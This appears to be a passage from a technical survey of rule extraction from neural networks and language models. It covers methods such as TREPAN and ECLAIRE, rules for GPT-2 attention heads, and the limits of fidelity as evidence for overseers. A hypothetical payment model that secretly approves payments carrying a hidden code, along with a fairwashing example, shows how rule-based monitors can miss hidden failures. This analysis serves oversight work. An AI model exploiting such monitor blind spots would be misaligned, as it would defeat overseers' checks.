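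MofN assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 passes on half its weight, which an on-off rule can't express. Towell and Shavlik made the units' response curves steeper so that the units would act more like switches. They also built their networks from existing rules, so each hidden unit started with a name, unlike the hidden units in most networks. They assumed that training would not change the units' meanings much.

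One test involved promoters, stretches of DNA that start a gene's expression. The network had 228 inputs and about 3,000 links. The extracted rules agreed with it on 99% of the training examples, compared with 87% for the older search, which needed 322 rules. On a second DNA task, the extracted rules agreed with the network on 93% of examples. But on examples the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time in the first task and 31% in the second, so someone studying the rules to learn about the network's mistakes would miss most of them.

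### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took the pedagogical route. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network only to label inputs and builds a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an output:

1. Record the network's output for every training example.
2. Find the branch where another question could raise fidelity most. Its priority is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
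3. Collect at least 1,000 inputs that would reach this branch. If there are too few training examples, generate more inputs and have the network label them.
4. Choose the best question with a single condition, then try to improve it by adding conditions to form an M-of-N question.
5. Close a new branch if further queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same output.
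6. Return to step 2 until no open branches remain or the tree has 15 questions.

Step 3 gives TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree learning, which has fewer examples to learn from in each branch as the tree grows. If each yes-or-no question splits the data evenly, a tree that starts with 1,000 examples has only about 31 in each branch after five questions.

TREPAN can find the rule for the first unit above (threshold 3) without seeing the weights. It rates questions by their gain ratio, which measures how well they separate the outputs. If all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally common, "is A on?" scores 0.19 and "are both A and B on?" scores 0.38. Adding C but still requiring only two gives "are at least two of A, B and C on?", which separates the outputs perfectly and scores 1.

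The generated inputs are not always realistic, because TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, and ignores correlations between features. For example, it might query a credit network about a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Some questions in the tree may then improve fidelity only on inputs that never occur.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. The trees had 9 to 12 questions on average. Their fidelity on test cases ranged from 85.7% for promoters to 95.9% for congressional voting records. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, TREPAN's trees were right in 81.8% of cases, ordinary trees in 71.0% and the networks in 84.5%. ILASP got no such benefit from the recipe networks, but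 it had far fewer labelled inputs to learn from.

### Working through the layers

In a deep network, a rule about one hidden unit refers to other hidden units, so an extraction method has to translate it into conditions on the inputs. DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) does this layer by layer, using decision trees that describe each hidden layer.

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) uses a similar procedure and illustrates it with a network that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has hidden layers of four units and two units. A tree learner first finds that the output is 0 when a certain unit in the second hidden layer has an activation of at most −0.37. It then finds that this condition holds when one unit in the first hidden layer has an activation of either at most 0.22 or above 0.75. The last step translates these two ranges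 into inputs. The activation is at most 0.22 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 when both are 1. Together, the rules give an output of 0 when the inputs are equal.

Trieu and Son's method records a network's activations on the training data and fits trees to them, without reading the weights. They call it decompositional, but each step is like a pedagogical method applied to one part of the network.

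Translating conditions layer by layer can produce a very large number of rules in a deep network. Suppose each condition on one layer translates into two alternative rules for the layer below, with two conditions each. One condition then becomes 2 rules after one layer, 8 after two, 128 after three and 32,768 after four. Removing duplicates and contradictions shortens the list, but it can remain very long. xDNN(ASP) avoids this growth by keeping the intermediate conditions as separate predicates, so its program grows only in proportion to the size of the network. But readers must then follow chains of conditions on hidden units, and Trieu and Son concede that the program may be hard to inspect by eye.

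Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced ECLAIRE in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. It uses the hidden layers in parallel rather than in a chain, building a classifier from each and combining them into one rule set. Its running time grows only polynomially. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it decompositional, but it could also count as a mixture, because it treats the inside of the network as data to learn from.

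Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, compare these methods with their own on 19,020 records from a gamma-ray telescope, each with 10 measurements. DeepRED and ECLAIRE extracted rules from a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.4 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
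| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.8 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, longer rule set | 44 | 1.9 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, shorter rule set | 24 | 1.9 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

DeepRED produced more rules, on average, than the telescope network's 3,232 weights. ECLAIRE reached the same fidelity with a thirteenth of the rules, which suggests that most of DeepRED's were unnecessary. The number of rules DeepRED produced also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9,799.

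This network is only slightly larger than the promoter network from 1993. The networks in Trieu and Son's main experiment are even smaller, with at most about 1,400 weights. ECLAIRE's better scaling is progress, but these results come from networks that are tiny by today's standards.

### Conditions from the weights, conclusions from the outputs

Bern2Edge more clearly combines weights and outputs. Gamal El-Din and colleagues first train a new network whose units have adjustable response curves (Bernstein polynomials). Each curve's turning points and inflection points, together with a regular grid, divide the range of the unit's weighted sum into intervals. Each condition in a rule requires one first-layer unit's sum to fall within a particular interval. The rule's conclusion is the output that the network gives most often for the training examples that meet all its conditions. The conditions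 therefore come from the first layer's weights and curves, while the deeper layers affect the rules only through the network's outputs.

Bern2Edge's two dozen rules are impressively few, but they are harder to read than ECLAIRE's. A condition in ECLAIRE concerns one measurement, such as "length above 40", while a Bern2Edge condition in the telescope experiment requires a weighted sum of three measurements to lie between two limits. The rules also don't cover every case, so a small decision tree handles the rest. On census data about adults' incomes, the rules covered between 78% and 96% of people, depending on the network and settings. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 128 units in that experiment increased the number of rules from 37 to 61.

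Fidelity in the table measures agreement with the network from which each method extracted its rules. For Bern2Edge, that is a smaller network that the researchers trained to imitate the original telescope network. An overseer responsible for the original network needs to know how often the rules agree with the original, which may be less often than the fidelity figure suggests. If the smaller network agrees with the original on 90% of cases, for example, a fidelity of 94.6% guarantees only 84.6% agreement between the rules and the original.

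The shorter rule set's higher fidelity is also odd. On the census data, shorter sets leave more people to the decision tree and are more accurate on those they cover. The fidelity scores on the telescope data may likewise depend on which cases the rules leave out.

Gamal El-Din and colleagues also put their units into a small language model, but they expect rules about such a model's internal features to be hard to interpret.

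### Agreement with the network or with the labels?

Trieu and Son's main experiment uses 1,000 artificial records, each with ten numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label is the exclusive or of the first two numbers after rounding, and the other eight are irrelevant. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units was 96.3% accurate, and the program extracted from it was 94% accurate. In a harder version, where the label depends on three numbers, the network was 91.9% accurate and the program 83.4%. They don't report how many rules the programs contained.

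They infer high fidelity because the two accuracies are close, but do not count how often the program and network agree. As with the bank's surrogate, the accuracies only set limits on fidelity. In the first experiment, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3%, if the program and network never make the same mistake, to 97.7%, if the program repeats all of the network's mistakes. In the harder experiment, the range is 75.3% to 91.5%.

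The algorithm as Trieu and Son write it has a further problem. The first tree learns to predict the correct labels in the training data from the last hidden layer, instead of predicting the network's outputs. The weights between that layer and the output then have no effect on the rules, and nothing would make the rules reproduce a mistake those weights caused.

The extracted programs still helped simplify the network. Only a few hidden units played a large part in the rules for the harder task, so Trieu and Son tried a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128. It was 92.1% accurate, about the same as the larger one.

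In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compare the rules with the network case by case. CORTEX is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree and gives more weight to errors on rare classes. Suppose a bank's data contain 900 approvals and 100 refusals. By CORTEX's default formula, mistaking a refusal for an approval carries a penalty of 10, while the opposite mistake carries a penalty of about 1.1. For a branch with 85 approvals and 15 refusals, predicting "approve" would give a total penalty of 150 and predicting "refuse" about 94. The tree therefore predicts "refuse", which differs from the network's output in 85 of the 100 cases. This might suit an overseer who mainly wants to know when refusals occur, but it lowers fidelity.

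Kopanja and colleagues used eight public datasets and networks with one or two hidden layers. For the two-layer networks, CORTEX produced between 10 and 53 rules on average, with fidelity between 84% and almost 100%. These are the results for a dataset of 6,497 wines in seven classes, alongside those of four other methods:

| Method | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 2 | 46.9% |
| CORTEX | 22 | 85.7% |
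| Ordinary decision tree | 144 | 100% |
| C4.5-PANE | 805 | 93.7% |
| REFNE | 6,308 | 55.4% |

In the first three rows, fidelity rises with the number of rules. Two rules can't predict all seven classes. But a longer list doesn't always match the network's answers more closely. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, and its thousands of rules still fail to cover 29% of the wines.

Kopanja and colleagues trained the networks on 70% of the data and fitted the rules to the remaining 30%, and they appear to have measured fidelity on that same 30%. That would explain the ordinary tree's perfect score, because a tree that can keep adding questions will eventually match every case it was fitted to. CORTEX's scores have the same weakness, although 22 rules for about 1,950 wines leave much less room for memorising. Craven and Shavlik's figures for TREPAN come from separate test cases, so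 they are better evidence of how a surrogate does on new inputs.

TREPAN itself does badly in this comparison, producing about 1,500 rules on every dataset. The credit data had only 300 cases to fit, so the figure looks like a counting error.

### Networks that translate into formulas

One can train a network that translates directly into a formula, instead of looking for rules that approximate a finished network. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The value of "not x" is 1 − x. The value of "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and the value of "x or y" is x + y, or 1 if that is greater than 1. A unit that adds up its inputs and limits the result to the range 0 to 1 can compute these operations exactly.

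A unit has such a reading only if all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias, the constant it adds to the weighted sum, has the right value. If p inputs have weight 1 and n inputs have weight −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an "and", and a bias of n makes it an "or". The formula puts "not" in front of each input with weight −1. For example, a unit with weights of 1 for x and −1 for y and a bias of 0 computes x − y, cut off at 0, which is "x and not y". If every unit meets both requirements, the formula and the network are the same function, so fidelity is 100% by construction.

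"At least two of three" does not meet the second requirement. A unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes it correctly for inputs of 0 and 1, but an "and" of three inputs needs a bias of −2 and an "or" needs 0. Leandro's procedure then splits the unit into a tree of two-input units and keeps the version closest to the original. The result has a form such as "(A and B) or C" or "(A or B) and C", each of which is wrong on one of the eight inputs. The formula is therefore an approximation, even though a single M-of-N rule would describe the unit exactly.

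Ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights, so Leandro compares three ways of forcing them. One lets the weights approach whole numbers gradually and rounds them at the end. This worked in all ten runs on MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark, but in none of the ten on breast cancer data. Another computes with rounded weights throughout training. It always yields whole numbers, but the biases often don't match, so the extracted formula is usually approximate. Leandro also adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. The units where a shortcut rejoins the network can always be read as "and" or "or" once their biases are right, but the layers in between may still need approximation.

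Across six datasets, Leandro found only one formula that needed no approximation. It classifies MONK-3 cases by body shape and jacket colour, and is right on 97.2% of the test cases. That result came from one run, and the same training method averaged 71.4% over ten runs. A formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs was 85% accurate on 61 patients, but this can't be typical either, because the ten runs reported for its training method all scored 60%.

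Leandro doesn't train unrestricted networks for comparison, so the study doesn't directly measure how the restriction affects accuracy. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the best of the three methods averaged 66.8% accuracy. Kopanja and colleagues' ordinary networks reached 100% on another version of those data, and CORTEX reproduced their predictions almost perfectly with about ten rules. For that task, approximate rules for an accurate network are more useful than an exact formula for one that is wrong a third of the time.

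## How far do rules reach into large language models?

CORTEX could describe the mushroom network in about ten rules because every mushroom came with the same list of attributes. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table for passages of only 64 tokens would need 3.2 million yes-or-no columns, one for each token in each position. A rule about "Montreal" in fifth place would also not apply when Montreal came sixth, so each position would need its own rule, much as a learner without variables needed a separate rule for each employee in the expense reports.

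A language model's output is also larger. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so there is no single decision for rules to imitate. One response is to write rules about parts of the model, but someone first has to find parts that rules can describe.

### Programs recovered from recurrent networks

Before transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers had some success extracting rules from networks that process sequences. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers. If many of these lists lead to the same behaviour from then on, a researcher can treat them as one state and record how each token moves the network between states. The result is a finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program. An automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs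 only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and works for strings of any length.

But the number of states can grow quickly. An automaton that checks whether round and square brackets match has to track which brackets are open and in what order. If up to ten can be open at once, it needs 2,047 states.

Transformers add another difficulty, because they can draw on any earlier token directly. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, note that the formalisms that suit recurrent networks can't capture all the patterns this allows. Researchers have designed programming languages that match what transformers can compute, and have trained transformers that are readable by design, as Leandro's networks are. But there has been little work on extracting rules from ordinary trained transformers, so program recovery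 has worked on small recurrent networks but not on language models.

### Attention and sparse autoencoder features

Friedman and colleagues write rules about individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. An attention head updates the vector at the current position with information from that position and earlier ones. It gives each of these positions a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of what they contain.

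The numbers in these vectors rarely have an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are called features, and a feature is active when it appears in the sum. Friedman and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the heads' inputs and trained a new one with 2,048 features on each head's output.

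The features come without names. People usually name one by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model summarise those texts. Friedman and colleagues object that this is subjective and often incomplete. They instead use the head's weights to calculate which input features activate an output feature.

### From attention scores to rules

Two scores determine how input features affect an output feature u:

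`value(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u`

`attn(q,k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ`

Here dₖ and d_q are the dictionary vectors of input features k and q, and the three W's are tables of the head's trained weights. The value score measures how much feature k promotes u when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a current position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. If fₖ(i) is the strength of feature k at position i, then:

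`activation of u at t = σ( Σ a(t,i) · fₖ(i) · value(k) )`

`a(t,i) ∝ exp( Σ f_q(t) · fₖ(i) · attn(q,k) )`

The first sum runs over all features k and all positions i up to the current position t, and σ usually replaces negative results with zero. The second sum runs over all pairs of features and gives the attention weight a(t,i). Apart from the autoencoder's error, which Friedman and colleagues leave out, these formulas are equivalent to the head's own computation. Keeping only a few of the pairs makes them an approximation.

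If both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [q] → u. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" came earlier in the text. "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132. In the notation of logic programs, the rule would be:

`active(T) :- token(T,then), token(S,if), before(S,T).`

The variables S and T stand for positions, so one rule covers "If" and "then" at any distance.

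An absence rule describes something that keeps the output feature off. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but it is weaker or off if "twitter" also appears. "Twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but a much lower value score (−0.007 against 0.119). It suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://". Suppose all the input features have strength 1. If the head attends only to "://", the total is 0.119. If "twitter" takes half the attention, the total falls to 0.056.

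Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. Suppose the head attends to every word equally, and "win" has a value score of 1, "lose" has −1 and all other words have 0. The feature is then active exactly when "win" occurs more often than "lose". This is like an M-of-N rule whose threshold is set by the number of times "lose" occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, but they report only a few such examples.

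### How well the rules fit GPT-2

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores, which requires only the weights. The second uses a small set of texts to calculate how sensitive the output feature is to each pair. With fewer rules, the second method found more of the cases where the feature was active, but it also gave more false alarms.

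The final description is a list of skip-gram rules, and it predicts that the feature is active if any rule applies. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, and some features need far fewer. The single pair "If … then" accounts for most of what one feature does, while a feature for cars needs a longer list, including "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

The rules fit best in the early layers. Features in higher layers generally had lower scores and needed more rules, which are also harder to read. In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to a token, so the rules are about tokens. In later layers, they are about features that need rules of their own. If a second-layer feature has 100 rules, and each of the two features in every rule has 100 first-layer rules, writing it out in tokens would take a million rules with up to four tokens each. Even this would leave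 out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between attention layers.

Two further limits apply even in the first layer. A rule concludes only that an unnamed feature of one head becomes active, so somebody still has to work out what that feature does, although Friedman and colleagues sometimes illustrate their rules with examples such as "Vancouver … speaks → English". The search also assumes that the same input feature attracts the attention and promotes the output. A feature that is active whenever the previous word is an adjective would break this assumption, because the attention depends on the word's position and the value depends on its meaning.

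### A test without the difficult cases

For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 passages that activated it most with 100 random passages in which its activation was zero. (Their appendix gives 150 of each.) The rules only had to predict whether the feature was active, not how strongly.

This test includes few difficult cases. The positive cases exclude passages that activate the feature weakly, and a random passage is unlikely to be a near miss, such as one that contains "If" and "then" but doesn't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours recall, the share of active cases that the rules find, over precision, the share of their positive predictions that are right. They also assign a precision of 100% to any rule set that makes no positive predictions.

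Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive cases can also make the rules look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose a rule set correctly flags 90% of the active cases and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. In a test with 100 of each, 90 of its 95 positive predictions are right, a precision of about 95%. Now suppose the feature is active at 1% of positions in ordinary text. Among 10,000 positions, the rules flag 90 of the 100 active ones but also 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so their precision falls to about 15%. An overseer who used the rules to search a large body of text would mostly find false alarms.

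The test is especially likely to miss errors in skip-gram rules that don't check whether a token is absent. The rule "://… com" is wrong on some addresses that contain "twitter", but few random passages contain all three tokens.

### How common are absence rules?

Friedman and colleagues find that, across all layers, most features with skip-gram rules also have a distractor, an input feature that attracts more attention than the promoting feature and has a negative value score. Distractors become more common in higher layers. For the first layer alone, they report in the abstract that "over a fourth" of features have absence rules, and in the introduction that over a third of skip-gram features have a distractor. The two figures are compatible, and the second may cover a smaller group of features, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

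The figure of 5% to 25% is the share of passages matching a skip-gram rule that also contain the distractor, not a share of features. A feature can therefore have an absence rule that seldom matters in ordinary text. All the feature counts are rough because Friedman and colleagues checked only the highest-scoring pair for each feature.

They did confirm that distractors have an effect. In the first layer, they took passages that matched a skip-gram rule and added the distracting word at the beginning one to four times. The output feature weakened as they added more copies. This is good evidence for reading rules from weights, because the texts that activate a feature most tend not to contain its distractors, so nobody could have found them by looking at those texts.

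### Readable units in larger models

GPT-2 small is the largest model for which Friedman and colleagues extracted rules. Researchers have tried to interpret the units of much larger models. Those interpretations would supply the predicates for rules, but the rules would still have to be extracted.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) also read features from weights, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They checked whether the ten tokens that each feature promotes most belonged together. One feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words, which amounts to a simple rule about the output. Only about a quarter of the Gemma features passed, although this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. The share was highest in the first and last layers, which may help explain why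 rules about words are hard to find in the middle of a model, where many features may have functions that no list of words describes.

For features that passed the test, the words reflected what the feature does. Liu and Deng switched off 100 such features per layer in the two larger models and measured the effect on the score of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, this had a greater effect than switching off a comparable feature that had failed the test.

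Another option is to use the neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers. Researchers had largely given up on them because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

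If this is right, rules can be written in terms of the model's own neurons, without training an autoencoder, which introduces its own errors. Using neurons would not necessarily make the rules longer, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

But "one main job" is a loose standard for a predicate. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The history explains the neuron, but a rule would have to list the alternatives. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

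In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel writer. A rule for this neuron would have two unrelated conditions but one conclusion. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports using neurons in the conclusions of rules more than in their conditions.

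Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the conditions more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. A language model that read only the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so this test has the same weakness as the GPT-2 test. If a neuron responded only to Colorado, the description "American states" would also do well, because few random passages mention any state. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

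Even with a perfect description of every neuron, explaining a model's output could involve a large number of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of activations in Qwen's expert layers, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 active neurons per layer for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. If each of these neurons needed a rule, explaining a single word would take more rules in a larger model.

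Other researchers doubt that the difficulty has changed much. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

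A single neuron can still be useful as a one-condition rule, such as "flag the text if this neuron is active". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually do better still.

### Plain-language rules from outputs alone

An overseer could ignore the inside of the model and learn rules from its answers, as ILASP did with the recipe networks. For text, the conditions could be ordinary sentences. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, describe a way of learning such rules:

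1. A language model reads 20 labelled examples and proposes five rules, such as "Headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity".
2. A language model applies each rule to each text and answers +1 or −1 for the two possible labels, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply.
3. The program discards rules that apply to less than 20% of the texts and gives the others weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.
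4. The language model sees the 20 examples with the largest errors and revises or adds rules. The process repeats until the results stop improving, with at most ten rules at a time.

When rules conflict, the prediction depends on their weights. At one stage of learning to predict which of two tweets people would share more, a rule about personal voice had a weight of 0.223 and a rule about clarity had 0.178. If no other rule or constant term matters, the second tweet has a 60% probability of being shared more when both rules favour it, and 51% when personal voice favours it but clarity favours the first.

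The table gives accuracy with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. In the last column, the model received the rules and weights and had to combine them itself.

| Task | Model without rules | Weighted rules | Model given rules and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect deceptive reviews | 53.9% | 70.9% | 65.4% |
| Detect stress in posts | 64.7% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Predict engagement with headlines | 61.2% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
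| Predict the impact of papers | 62.5% | 64.6% | 55.2% |
| Detect AI-generated text | 82.4% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Predict the more shared tweet | 63.5% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

The weighted rules did best on all six tasks. A simple formula combined the rules better than the model did, so an overseer who gives a model weighted rules shouldn't assume it will apply the weights correctly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and judged the rules in this experiment, but the labels came from the datasets, so the rules don't describe DeepSeek-V3.2 or any other model. The table shows accuracy, not fidelity. To describe a model, an overseer would have to use that model's answers as the labels, and this experiment doesn't show how high the fidelity would be.

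Writing rules as sentences removes the need to define predicates in advance, a requirement that limits ILP, but it makes the conditions less definite. Anyone can check whether a text contains "If" before "then", but whether a tweet "conveys authenticity" depends on the judge, which here is another neural network. If that judge consistently misapplies a rule, the weights will adjust to the error, and the rules could then predict well while meaning something different to a human reader.

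## What does a high fidelity score tell an overseer?

An overseer who learned rules from a model's own answers would want to know how often the two agree. Fidelity is the probability of agreement over a particular distribution of inputs. For a model f, a surrogate g and a distribution D:

`fidelity = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from D`

Nobody can observe this probability directly, so analysts estimate it from a test set.

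The choice of D can greatly change the score. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a bank's network on 99% of applicants over 25 and on 60% of younger ones. If one applicant in 20 is young, fidelity is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%. At a new university branch where half the applicants are young, the same surrogate and network would have a fidelity of 79.5%.

The same problem affects surrogates for single decisions, which analysts usually test on variations of the original input. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most variations were far from the original, where the surrogate happened to agree better with the model. The average agreement therefore overstated how well the surrogate matched the model near the decision it was meant to explain.

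A score also needs a baseline. If the bank's network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" has 95% fidelity. A surrogate with 97% fidelity only cuts the disagreements from 5% to 3%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For the bank, that would mean reporting the 60% fidelity for young applicants alongside the overall 97%.

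### Rare failures

Suppose a model that screens payments correctly handles 99.5% of them but wrongly approves the other 0.5% because they carry a certain reference code. A surrogate that describes the correct behaviour perfectly but omits the code has 99.5% fidelity and detects none of the misbehaviour. At a million payments a day, it would miss 5,000 wrongful approvals.

Suppose another surrogate predicts every wrongful approval but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other payments. Its fidelity is 99.005%, so an analyst who chooses by fidelity would pick the surrogate that detects nothing. Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules similarly missed most of the network's mistakes despite their high fidelity.

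A small test set may not contain the failure at all. If the surrogate and the model disagree on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5%, this is 61% with 100 samples, and it takes 598 samples to bring it below 5%. Setting the probability to 5% gives the general formula:

`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p`

If n samples show no disagreement between a system and its surrogate, the disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 samples, or about 47,000 if one of them shows a disagreement. Even with that bound, a system that makes a million decisions a day could have 100 disagreements a day.

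Running a small classifier 30,000 times takes little compute, but the bound holds only if the samples are new, because a surrogate that analysts have revised to fit certain inputs will agree with the classifier on those inputs. Testing a single rule can take far more samples. If the rule applies to 1% of inputs, an analyst needs about 3 million ordinary inputs to find 30,000 that test it.

The bound also covers only the distribution that the samples came from. Suppose the reference code appears in one ordinary payment in a billion. A test with 30,000 payments then has a 0.003% chance of including it, but a thief who knows the code can put it on every payment. An analyst can search for such inputs. The bound would not apply to the results, because they would not be a random sample, but a single counterexample would prove the surrogate incomplete. If the search finds none, ruling out counterexamples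 across a stated set of inputs still requires a proof.

### Same outputs, different computation

If two conditions always occur together in D, a surrogate can use either one without any change in fidelity. This is why a rule about regular payments could imitate a network that relied on postcodes. More samples from D would not separate the two conditions, so an analyst has to test inputs outside D where only one of them holds.

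Even if the surrogate and the model agreed on every possible input, they might compute the answer differently. For example, one program can multiply two digits by repeated addition while another looks up the answer in a table. With complete agreement, someone who only wants to predict the outputs can ignore this difference. But overseers almost always know about agreement only on a sample, so they need some reason to think that the surrogate works as the model does before they can expect the two to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

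In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether agreement carries over to new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the part of each model that decides which earlier bracket to attend to.

One simplification reduced the vectors in that part to a few dimensions. With only four, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

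Another simplification made the model attend only to the single highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on new patterns too. But when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right only about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. An overseer relying on the simplified version would have expected correct answers in some cases where the original failed.

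Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they simplified individual attention heads in larger models trained to complete Java code. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so not every new kind of input produces one. These models were still small, but the simplified versions kept nearly all of the original weights. A rule set that analysts fit only to outputs has even less in common with the original, so there is less reason to expect it to keep agreeing on new kinds of input.

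*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates one possible cause in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two leading principal components of its internal representations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four components. Keeping only the highest-variance components can therefore discard a feature that the network uses but represents weakly.

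### Surrogates that hide unequal treatment

The surrogates described so far were meant to imitate the model faithfully, but a company can also choose one that makes its model look fairer than it is. This practice is called fairwashing. The paper *Fairwashing* (2019) measures unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for credit, and 50 of them belong to a minority. The network approves 570 of the 950 others (60%) but only 20 of the 50 minority applicants (40%). A surrogate copies every decision except that it approves ten more minority applicants. Its fidelity is 99%, but it approves 60% of both groups, so it hides the network's 20-point gap. If the minority were a smaller share of applicants, a surrogate could hide the same gap with even higher fidelity.

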